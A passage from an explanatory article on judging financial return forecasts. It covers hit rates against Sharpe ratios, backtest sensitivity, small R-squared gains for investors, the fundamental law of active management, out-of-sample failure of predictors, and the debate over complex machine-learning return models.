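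If that reading is right, the hit rate summarizes the trading results rather than separately measuring forecasting skill. It also leaves out trading costs and the size of losses. xLSTM and PsLSTM had almost the same Sharpe ratio, but PsLSTM traded nearly twice as much, so costs would reduce its returns more. VxLSTM ranked only sixth by Sharpe ratio but had the smallest maximum loss from peak to trough, 11.8% compared with 22.9% for VLSTM. A cost of one basis point (a hundredth of a percent) per unit traded would have wiped out VLSTM's gains on 11 of the 65 contracts, and it made no gain on four others even before costs. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues say that futures typically cost about one basis point to trade, and sometimes less.

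The rankings also depend on how the researchers built each model. As a check, Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues required every network to have between one and two million parameters (adjustable numbers). They describe the order as essentially unchanged, but LPatchTST's Sharpe ratio fell from 2.29 to 0.56 and its hit rate from 57.2% to 53.2% after they enlarged it to reach that range.

### A hit rate of 70% on the DAX

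Some reported hit rates are so high that they need checking before anyone compares them with profits. *WaVeFuse* (Bohra and Vijay, 2026) presents a neural network that forecasts the next day's closing level of four share indices. The network's hit rate was 70.5% on the DAX, the main German index, and as high as 78.3% on the Korean KOSPI. The test is reported as covering 365 trading days, all in 2023, but that year had only about 250. Over 365 days, a hit rate of 70.5% is almost eight standard errors above 50%, so luck can't explain it.

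Under the arcsine formula from the previous section, the DAX hit rate implies a forecast correlation of about 0.60, so the forecasts would explain about 36% of the variance of daily returns. For the KOSPI, they would explain 60%. According to Pfeffer and colleagues, machine-learning models typically explain a few percent at most on new data. Bohra and Vijay's R-squared of 0.81 for the DAX measures fit to the level of the index, not to daily returns. The level moves slowly, so even a forecast that repeats yesterday's price can score well.

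The size of the errors doesn't fit such a high correlation either. The DAX forecasts missed by 1.14% on average. A share index usually moves by less than that in a day, so a forecast of no change would probably have been closer.

The definition of a hit may explain the difference between the two figures. Bohra and Vijay compare the change from one forecast to the next with the change in the actual price. If the forecasts were consistently too low by about the same amount, the changes between them could still follow the market closely. But a trader who compared each forecast with that day's price would see a predicted fall nearly every day. The 70.5% hit rate doesn't measure how that trader would have done.

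Another possible explanation is that the network received information about the future. Bohra and Vijay use a wavelet filter to remove short-lived fluctuations from the prices before the network sees them. Their published algorithm smooths each block of data in a single pass, so the smoothed price for one day also depends on prices from later days. They consider this safe because they keep the test period out of the training data. But if they smoothed the test period in the same way, the network's inputs would have contained information about the price it was forecasting.

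Across the four indices, the average hit rate was 74% and the average Sharpe ratio was 3.69 after costs of 0.1%, which is high but lower than the hit rate suggests. Suppose a trader stakes the same amount each day, daily volatility is 1%, and each day's forecast is unrelated to the last. The Sharpe ratio after costs would then be about 4.9 if the hits were unrelated to the size of the moves, and about 8.5 under the jointly normal model. Either the correct forecasts came on smaller moves than the wrong ones, or the strategy did not act on every forecast.

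### The case against judging forecasts by backtests

Hit rates can mislead, but Merchant, Guthrie and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Financial World Modeling*, argue against judging every forecast by a simulated trading record (a backtest) instead. They trained neural networks in 18 different ways on second-by-second data for US shares, and used them to forecast returns over the next 15 minutes in 32 months between 2008 and 2025. Their main measure is the rank correlation across shares between the forecasts and the returns that followed. The best network reached 0.031, which corresponds to being right about 51% of the time on whether a share will do better or worse than the typical one.

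Merchant and colleagues give two reasons for preferring forecast correlation to the Sharpe ratio. First, a forecast can contain information that is worth less than the cost of trading on it, so a poor Sharpe ratio doesn't show that the forecast is uninformative. Second, the Sharpe ratio depends on the backtest as well as the forecast, because whoever runs the backtest must choose which shares to trade, how much to put into each, how often to adjust the positions and what price to assume for the trades.

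To measure how much these decisions matter, they ran 2,448 versions of the backtest. The versions differ in how much of the spread the trader pays. The spread is the gap between a trader's buying and selling prices, and it is the main trading cost. The table shows how closely forecast correlation tracked the Sharpe ratio across the 18 methods. Its last column shows how much the Sharpe ratio changed depending on whether positions were adjusted once a day or at every forecast.

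| Share of the quoted spread paid | Correlation with the Sharpe ratio averaged over backtests | Average correlation within a single backtest | Effect of trading frequency on the Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.49 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.41 | 11.9 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 17.2 |
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.29 | 24.7 |

When trading has no transaction costs, forecast correlation predicts the average Sharpe ratio very well, but the relationship is much weaker in any single backtest. Ranking methods by their Sharpe ratios in one backtest therefore partly measures how well they happen to suit that backtest, which is a good reason not to judge a forecast by one backtest alone.

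The case for forecast correlation weakens as trading costs rise. When the trader pays the whole spread, its correlation with the average Sharpe ratio drops to 0.46, just short of statistical significance with only 18 methods. Costs depend on how often a forecast changes, which forecast correlation doesn't measure. Some of the variation between backtests comes from choices no sensible trader would make, such as adjusting every position at every forecast while paying the full spread. Forecast correlation is the steadier way to compare forecasts, but an investor deciding whether to trade on one still needs a backtest with realistic costs.

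Forecast correlation can depend heavily on the test period. When Merchant and colleagues repeated the return forecasts with ten random seeds in each of ten months, the month accounted for 97.2% of the variation in the score. Two models tested in different periods are therefore hard to compare, whatever the measure. A rank correlation across shares also ignores the direction of the market. If a forecaster predicts that ten shares will rise and all ten fall, the hit rate is zero, but the rank correlation is perfect if the forecaster put the shares in the right order. Rank correlation therefore suits a trader who buys the most promising shares and sells the others short, but not one deciding whether to own shares at all.

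A hit rate also does not depend on the choices made in a backtest, but it uses less of the data than a correlation does. In the jointly normal model, a hit rate needs about two and a half times as many periods as a correlation to measure a small amount of skill with the same precision.

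## Can a forecast barely better than chance still help an investor?

A good forecast of next month's return on the US share market explains less than 1% of the variance. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, showed that such a forecast can still raise the average return by about a third for an investor who holds more shares when the forecast is higher.

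### R-squared against the squared Sharpe ratio

Campbell and Thompson write the return on shares above the riskless rate as

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average, $x_t$ is the part that can be predicted (it averages zero), and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is an unpredictable shock. R-squared is the variance of $x_t$ as a share of the total variance. Their investor divides money between shares and a riskless asset, and wants a high average return but dislikes variance. The best proportion to hold in shares is then the expected excess return divided by $\gamma$ times the variance, where $\gamma$ measures how much the investor dislikes risk.

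An investor who can't see $x_t$ always holds the same proportion and earns an average excess return of $S^2/\gamma$, where $S$ is the Sharpe ratio of shares. One who sees $x_t$ holds more when it is positive and less when it is negative, so the large positions coincide with the high expected returns. The average excess return becomes

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2+R^2}{1-R^2}$$

When both quantities are small, the proportional gain over $S^2/\gamma$ is close to $R^2/S^2$.

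In Campbell and Thompson's data since 1871, shares had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108, which is 1.2% when squared. One of their predictors, the smoothed earnings-price ratio, divides average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years by the current price. It had an R-squared of 0.43% on new data. Dividing 0.43 by 1.2 gives a 36% increase in expected return. For an investor with a risk aversion of three, that adds 1.7 percentage points a year to a return of about 4.7%.

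Over a year, the same predictor had an R-squared of 7.9%, compared with a squared Sharpe ratio of 11.8%. Campbell and Thompson report a gain of 67%, but the approximation is less accurate at this horizon, and the full formula gives 81%.

By the same arithmetic, a monthly R-squared of 5% would multiply the average return by more than five, so Campbell and Thompson argue that investors should suspect that such regressions are spurious.

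### The equivalent hit rate

An R-squared of 0.43% corresponds to a forecast correlation of 0.066, which the arcsine formula converts into a hit rate of 52.1%. This is how often the forecast correctly predicts whether the month's return will be above or below its average.

The plain hit rate would barely improve. If returns are normal with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108, the base rate, or share of months with a positive return, is about 54%. The predictable part is usually smaller than the average return, so the forecast would be negative in only about one month in 20. In those months, the chance of a fall would be only about 51%. Following the sign of the forecast would therefore raise the hit rate by about a tenth of a percentage point compared with always saying "up".

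Campbell and Thompson's own forecasts would not add even that, because they replaced every negative forecast with zero. The 36% gain comes entirely from holding more shares in some months than in others.

### Pay for extra risk

The investor who uses the forecast also takes more risk. With positions chosen this way, exactly half of the average excess return compensates for variance, so the extra 1.7 points a year are worth only about 0.9 points to the investor with a risk aversion of three. The portfolio's annual Sharpe ratio rises from 0.37 to about 0.44.

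Campbell and Thompson also calculated the benefit under realistic limits. The investor could not sell shares short or put more than 150% of their wealth into them, and estimated volatility from the past five years. The table gives the yearly fee this investor would have been willing to pay to use monthly forecasts from the smoothed earnings-price ratio instead of the historical average return.

| Version of the forecast | 1927–1956 | 1956–1980 | 1980–2005 |
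|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.53% | 0.75% | −2.73% |
| Intercept above zero, slope between zero and one | 1.14% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| Intercept fixed at zero, slope at one | 1.89% | −0.04% | 0.46% |

The second version, with the R-squared of 0.43%, was worth about 0.5% a year averaged over the three periods, and nearly all of that came before 1956. One reason for the shortfall is the limit on borrowing. When the average return on shares already puts investors at the limit, a higher forecast doesn't change how much they invest. The figures also leave out trading costs, although an investor who uses the historical average would pay some of those too.

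### Acting on evidence that is not significant

An investor has to choose a portfolio whether or not a statistical test can rule out that a predictor has no effect. Kandel and Stambaugh (1996), in *On the Predictability of Stock Returns*, studied this choice for a Bayesian investor, who starts with a belief about how predictable returns are and revises it using the data. They found that the current value of a predictor can substantially influence the portfolio even when the regression looks weak by the usual measures, and even when the investor starts out sceptical. In the working-paper version, Kandel and Stambaugh (1995) note that this can happen when a test would not reject the hypothesis of no predictability.

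An invented example shows how such a forecast can help. Suppose the average excess return on shares is 0.5% a month, with a monthly volatility of 4.5%. Suppose also that, in 42 years of data, returns averaged 0.3 percentage points higher in the month after a predictor was one standard deviation above its average, with a standard error of 0.2 points. The t-statistic is 1.5 and the p-value is 0.13, so the result is not significant. The R-squared is 0.44%, close to Campbell and Thompson's.

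An investor with a risk aversion of three who ignored the predictor would hold 82% in shares every month. One with no strong prior belief would take the estimate at face value and hold 132% when the predictor is one standard deviation above average and 33% when it is one below. A more sceptical investor, whose prior belief favours no effect and carries as much weight as the data, would halve the estimate and hold 107% and 58% in the same two cases, which is still a big change of portfolio for a p-value of 0.13.

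The result depends on the prior belief. An investor who found the predictor after trying dozens of others could reasonably hold a much stronger prior against it. With a prior standard deviation of 0.05% for the effect, the holding after a favourable signal would be only 85%. Kandel and Stambaugh's argument is about how to act on weak evidence, and it doesn't establish that investors who did so made money.

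### Using only the predicted sign

The title of Xu's 2004 paper, *Small levels of predictability and large economic gains*, sums up the optimistic view. But a real investor has to estimate the size of each month's expected return, and errors in that estimate can outweigh the forecast's benefit.

*Return Predictability, Economic Profits, and Model Mis-Specification* (Han, 2006), a conference paper, tested how much of a forecast an investor should use. The investor divided money between the S&P 500 and one-month Treasury bills, using forecasts from four statistical models of increasing complexity. Han estimated the models on data from before 1979, tested them on 1979 to 1998 and re-estimated them every five years.

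With no limits on the portfolio, the forecasts did badly. One model that used the Treasury bill yield had a Sharpe ratio of 0.08, compared with 0.43 for holding shares. Another model, which used the bill yield and the default spread (the gap between the yields of riskier and safer corporate bonds), sometimes had the investor hold shares worth more than eight times their wealth, and at other times sell short more than nine times their wealth. The table shows the same model's results as Han narrowed the range of allowed positions.

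| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 1979–1998 |
|---|---|
| Forecast, 0% to 200% in shares | 0.56 |
| Forecast, 0% to 100% in shares | 0.65 |
| Forecast, either 0% or 100% in shares | 0.74 |
| Shares throughout | 0.43 |
| Coin toss between 0% and 100%, average | 0.28 |

The last of the three forecast strategies uses only the sign of the forecast, holding shares if the predicted excess return is positive and bills otherwise. Han concludes that investors did better by predicting the sign and ignoring the magnitude. In the jointly normal model, by contrast, scaling the position to the forecast raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.40 to 0.50. Han's forecasts were evidently too noisy for their magnitude to be useful.

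The rise in Sharpe ratio from 0.65 to 0.74 is not strong evidence by itself. Over 20 years a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.22, so the difference would be significant only if the two portfolios' returns had a correlation of about 0.98 or more. The sign strategy did beat at least 90% of the 5,000 coin-toss portfolios, whose 90th percentile was 0.51. But in both 1994–1998 and 1999–2003 it trailed a benchmark that used no predictors. Han's forecasts remained useful with trading costs of up to about 0.5%, but at 1% this pair of predictors did worse than the benchmarks.

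### Many small bets

So far the investor has made one bet a month, but applying the same small skill to many independent bets gives a much higher Sharpe ratio. A single bet with a forecast correlation of $\rho$, staked in proportion to the forecast, has a Sharpe ratio of about $\rho$. With $N$ such bets, the average profit is $N$ times as large but the standard deviation of profit is only $\sqrt{N}$ times as large, so the Sharpe ratio is about $\rho\sqrt{N}$.

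The economist Richard Grinold published this in 1989 as the fundamental law of active management. As set out in *Rethinking The Fundamental Law of Active Management* (2017), the law is

$$IR = IC \times \sqrt{BR}$$

IR is the information ratio, a Sharpe ratio measured against a benchmark. IC is the information coefficient, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and BR is breadth, the number of independent bets a year.

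The daily forecaster with a 51% hit rate had a forecast correlation of 0.031 and an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 on one asset. With the same correlation on 100 independent bets a day, or 25,200 a year, the fundamental law of active management gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 5 before costs (0.031 × √25,200).

But bets on 100 stocks are rarely independent, because their profits on the same day are correlated. The correction for correlated hits applies here too. With a correlation of $c$, $N$ bets are equivalent to only $N/(1+(N-1)c)$ independent ones. The table applies this to the 51% forecaster.

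| Correlation between bets | Equivalent independent bets out of 100 | Sharpe ratio, 100 bets a day | Sharpe ratio, 1,000 bets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A correlation of only 0.05 between bets cuts the information ratio from 5 to 2, and making ten times as many bets hardly raises it. Kraut, Michaud and Michaud (2005), in *Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha*, likewise argue that when managers' bets depend on a few common factors, such as a preference for small companies, their information ratio has an upper bound however many shares they hold.

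Unsteady skill also lowers the Sharpe ratio. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* proposes dividing the average information coefficient by its standard deviation over time. The result would match Grinold's law if the coefficient varied only because each day has a limited number of bets. If the forecaster's true correlation also varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around its average of 0.031, the 51% forecaster's Sharpe ratio on 100 bets falls from 5.0 to 3.5, the same drop that a correlation of 0.01 between bets would cause.

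Spreading trades across more assets lowers risk but doesn't raise the profit per dollar traded. A cost of 0.028% of the amount traded erased the 51% forecaster's gain on one asset, and it would also erase the gain on 100.

### Valuable but undetectable

A strategy on a single asset with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.40 needs about 24 years before its average return reaches significance, as calculated earlier, and 49 years for an 80% chance of detecting it. An investor with a risk aversion of three who knew that the ratio was 0.40 would still use the strategy to earn an extra 5.3% a year on average, and would pay a fee of up to 2.7% a year for it.

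The same is true of shares themselves. At Campbell and Thompson's annual Sharpe ratio of 0.37, the reward for holding shares instead of bills takes about 27 years to become statistically significant, yet few people conclude from a shorter record that shares are worthless.

Predictors of the market are harder still to confirm. With a true R-squared of 0.43%, a monthly regression would need about 890 months of data, or 74 years, for its slope to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. Using a model in which the expected return on shares drifts around its average, Brennan and Xia similarly find that predictability is hard to detect with standard regressions even when it is strong enough to move valuation ratios a lot and benefit investors significantly. The economist John Cochrane estimates from the dividend-price ratio that the expected yearly return on shares has a standard deviation of about five percentage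 points. With an average premium of about 6%, the expected premium would then often be as low as 1% or as high as 11%.

A forecaster who makes enough independent bets can show a significant profit quickly. The 51% forecaster with 100 independent bets a day and a Sharpe ratio of 5 would need about 39 trading days. There is therefore reason for some doubt when someone claims a high Sharpe ratio but says they haven't had time to prove it.

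But worthless strategies are also hard to tell from valuable ones. Suppose one strategy in ten has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and the other nine have a true ratio of zero. After ten years, about half of the good strategies and 10% of the worthless ones will have a measured ratio of 0.40 or more. Since there are nine times as many worthless strategies, only about 35% of those with such a record are good. A mean-variance investor who picked one of these should stake roughly a third as much as on a strategy they knew to be good.

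### Why predictors fail on new data

The main objection to this is that the predictors have a poor record outside the data used to find them. Goyal and Welch, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, examined the standard ones, including dividend yields, interest rates and the ratio of companies' book value to market value. Papers on these variables typically reported that they predicted returns well within the data used to estimate the regression, although Campbell and Thompson found that over long records many were not statistically significant even there. When Goyal and Welch used only the data available at the time of each forecast, the historical average return almost always predicted better than these variables did.

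Campbell and Thompson replied to them that a regression on a short record can give absurd results that no investor would act on. In the early 1930s, for instance, earnings were very high relative to prices, which should predict good returns, but the estimated slope was negative, so the regression forecast losses. Campbell and Thompson replaced slopes with the wrong sign and negative forecasts of the excess return with zero. For monthly returns, five of their 12 predictors beat the historical average without these restrictions, and eight did with them.

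This reply involves some hindsight, because they took the "right" sign from the full sample, though in most cases theory suggests the same sign. The restricted forecasts also did less well in later decades.

Estimation error explains much of the failure. An investor who estimates the slope from $n$ months of data makes an error that adds about $1/n$ of the variance of returns to the squared forecast error. The R-squared to expect on new data is therefore roughly

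$$R^2_{\text{new}} \approx R^2 - \frac{1}{n}$$

and the value of the forecast to a mean-variance investor shrinks in the same proportion. With a true R-squared of 0.43%, it takes 233 months, or more than 19 years, just to break even with the historical average. After 40 years of data about half of the value is left. A real predictor can thus fail Goyal and Welch's test for decades, and an investor who used it naively would have gained nothing from it in that time.

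Shrinking the estimated slope towards zero reduces the damage. With 20 years of data, the best multiplier in this example is about one half, which keeps half of the gain instead of none. An investor doesn't know the true R-squared and so can only guess at the multiplier, but the restrictions Campbell and Thompson propose have a similar effect. Campbell and Thompson point out that even a false restriction can improve forecasts if it removes more noise than it adds bias.

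Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 papers that appeared after the first study. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in regressions on the full data. Half of the rest predicted poorly on new data, which leaves fewer than ten of the 29. The variables that lost their significance in the full sample were probably lucky finds or relationships that have since weakened, because estimation error can't account for that loss.

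Selection can affect tests on new data too. *Is Time-Series Based Predictability Evident in Real Time?* (2001) reports that evidence of predictability is very sensitive to minor changes in the choice of predictors, assets and estimation period.

### Strong statistics, small gains

Campbell and Thompson's formula assumes constant volatility. Cederburg, Johnson and O'Doherty (2023), in *On the Economic Significance of Stock Return Predictability*, let volatility change over time and evaluated 26 predictors from the standpoint of Bayesian investors. They found that several popular predictors with impressive statistics brought little economic gain.

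Forecasts with the same R-squared can differ in value to an investor, partly because some predictors take extreme values mainly when markets are volatile. Suppose volatility is 3% in half of all months and 6% in the other half, and a signal moves the expected return up or down by 0.3%, but only in one kind of month. R-squared over the whole record is 0.2% whichever kind it is. The investor's gain depends on the squared ratio of the signal to volatility in the months when the signal arrives, which is 1% in calm months and 0.25% in turbulent ones. The signal is therefore worth four times as much if it arrives in calm months.

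Predictors were also less useful if their signals faded quickly or if their values included rare extremes, since a few unusual months may then account for a regression's good fit. But Cederburg and colleagues found that investors who allowed for changing volatility in their forecasts made substantial gains in real time.

### The dispute over complex models

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that using thousands of predictors at once can improve forecasts, even though one might expect it to worsen estimation error. They turned 15 standard variables into as many as 12,000 "random features", each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the 15. They regressed monthly US market returns on these features, using as little as the last 12 months of data.

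With more coefficients than observations, many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly. The method chooses the smallest ones, and a ridge penalty usually shrinks them further. Kelly and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, expected performance on new data rises with the number of features. Between 1926 and 2020, the improvement in the Sharpe ratio over holding the market reached about 0.47 a year, with a t-statistic near three, but the R-squared on new data was substantially negative for most of the models.

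They attribute the negative R-squared to the scale of the forecasts. Forecasts can be too large and still be profitable to trade on, like the noisy forecasts that were less accurate than a forecast of zero. This part of their argument is sound, but their critics dispute whether the models learned anything.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows that the forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in the training data. The weight on each depends on how similar the 15 variables were in that month to their values now. With $g_t$ for the list of variables in month $t$, the similarity is approximately

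$$\exp\!\left(-2\,\lVert g_t - g_{t-k}\rVert^2\right)$$

Most of the variables change slowly, so the most similar months are nearly always the most recent ones. The forecast is then high when recent returns were high, which is a momentum strategy. When the variables become more volatile, all the similarities fall and the position shrinks.

Nagel tested this account in two ways. He first added an artificial component to the returns so that rises tended to precede falls. A method that learned from the data would have switched to betting on reversals, but this one kept betting on momentum and lost money. He then replaced the variables with simulated ones that kept the originals' persistence and changing volatility but lost most of their predictive content. The abnormal returns barely changed. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model extracts predictive information from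 12 months of data.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, changed one detail of Kelly and colleagues' method by adding the constant that had been left out of the regression. If the features have no predictive power, the best penalty is infinite, and the forecast becomes the average return over the training window. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios for strategies with 12-month windows.

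| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Position set by the average return of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 12,000 features, the penalty Kelly and colleagues favour | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Over the full period, the unpenalised model earned a return beyond what its market exposure explains, with a t-statistic of 3.18. The t-statistic fell to 1.46 when Guo and colleagues also controlled for the strategy based on the 12-month average. Since 1975, neither strategy has matched the Sharpe ratio of holding the market. Guo and colleagues also ran trials that replaced the model's current features with randomly chosen blocks of past ones, and about two-thirds of these trials produced a higher Sharpe ratio than the current features did.

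Guo and colleagues conclude that the standard variables have no true forecasting power. They have strong evidence about where the model's profits come from, but weaker evidence for this wider claim. A predictor with an R-squared of 0.43% would be undetectable in regressions on 12 months of data, whatever the method. Guo and colleagues also report that an automatic procedure chose the heaviest available penalty in 48% of months, but the procedure judged each penalty on a single month's return, so its choices were bound to be erratic.

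In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) reply that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity (its number of features) from its effective complexity after shrinkage, and discuss how complex models learn in small samples. That distinction doesn't answer Nagel's experiment with reversals, in which the model traded against a pattern present in its training data.

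Forecasts may be more useful to an investor when models learn from many shares at once. Nagel notes that a model can then average over similar companies as well as similar months, so it may need fewer years of data. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) builds portfolios this way from 180 months of data. It compares a dense method, which spreads weight over all candidate features, with a sparse one, which selects a few of them. The dense method did better with up to 1,000 candidates per month of data, but the sparse method had the higher Sharpe ratio with 2.4 million per month. An investor would have had to choose the method and the number of candidates before seeing either result.
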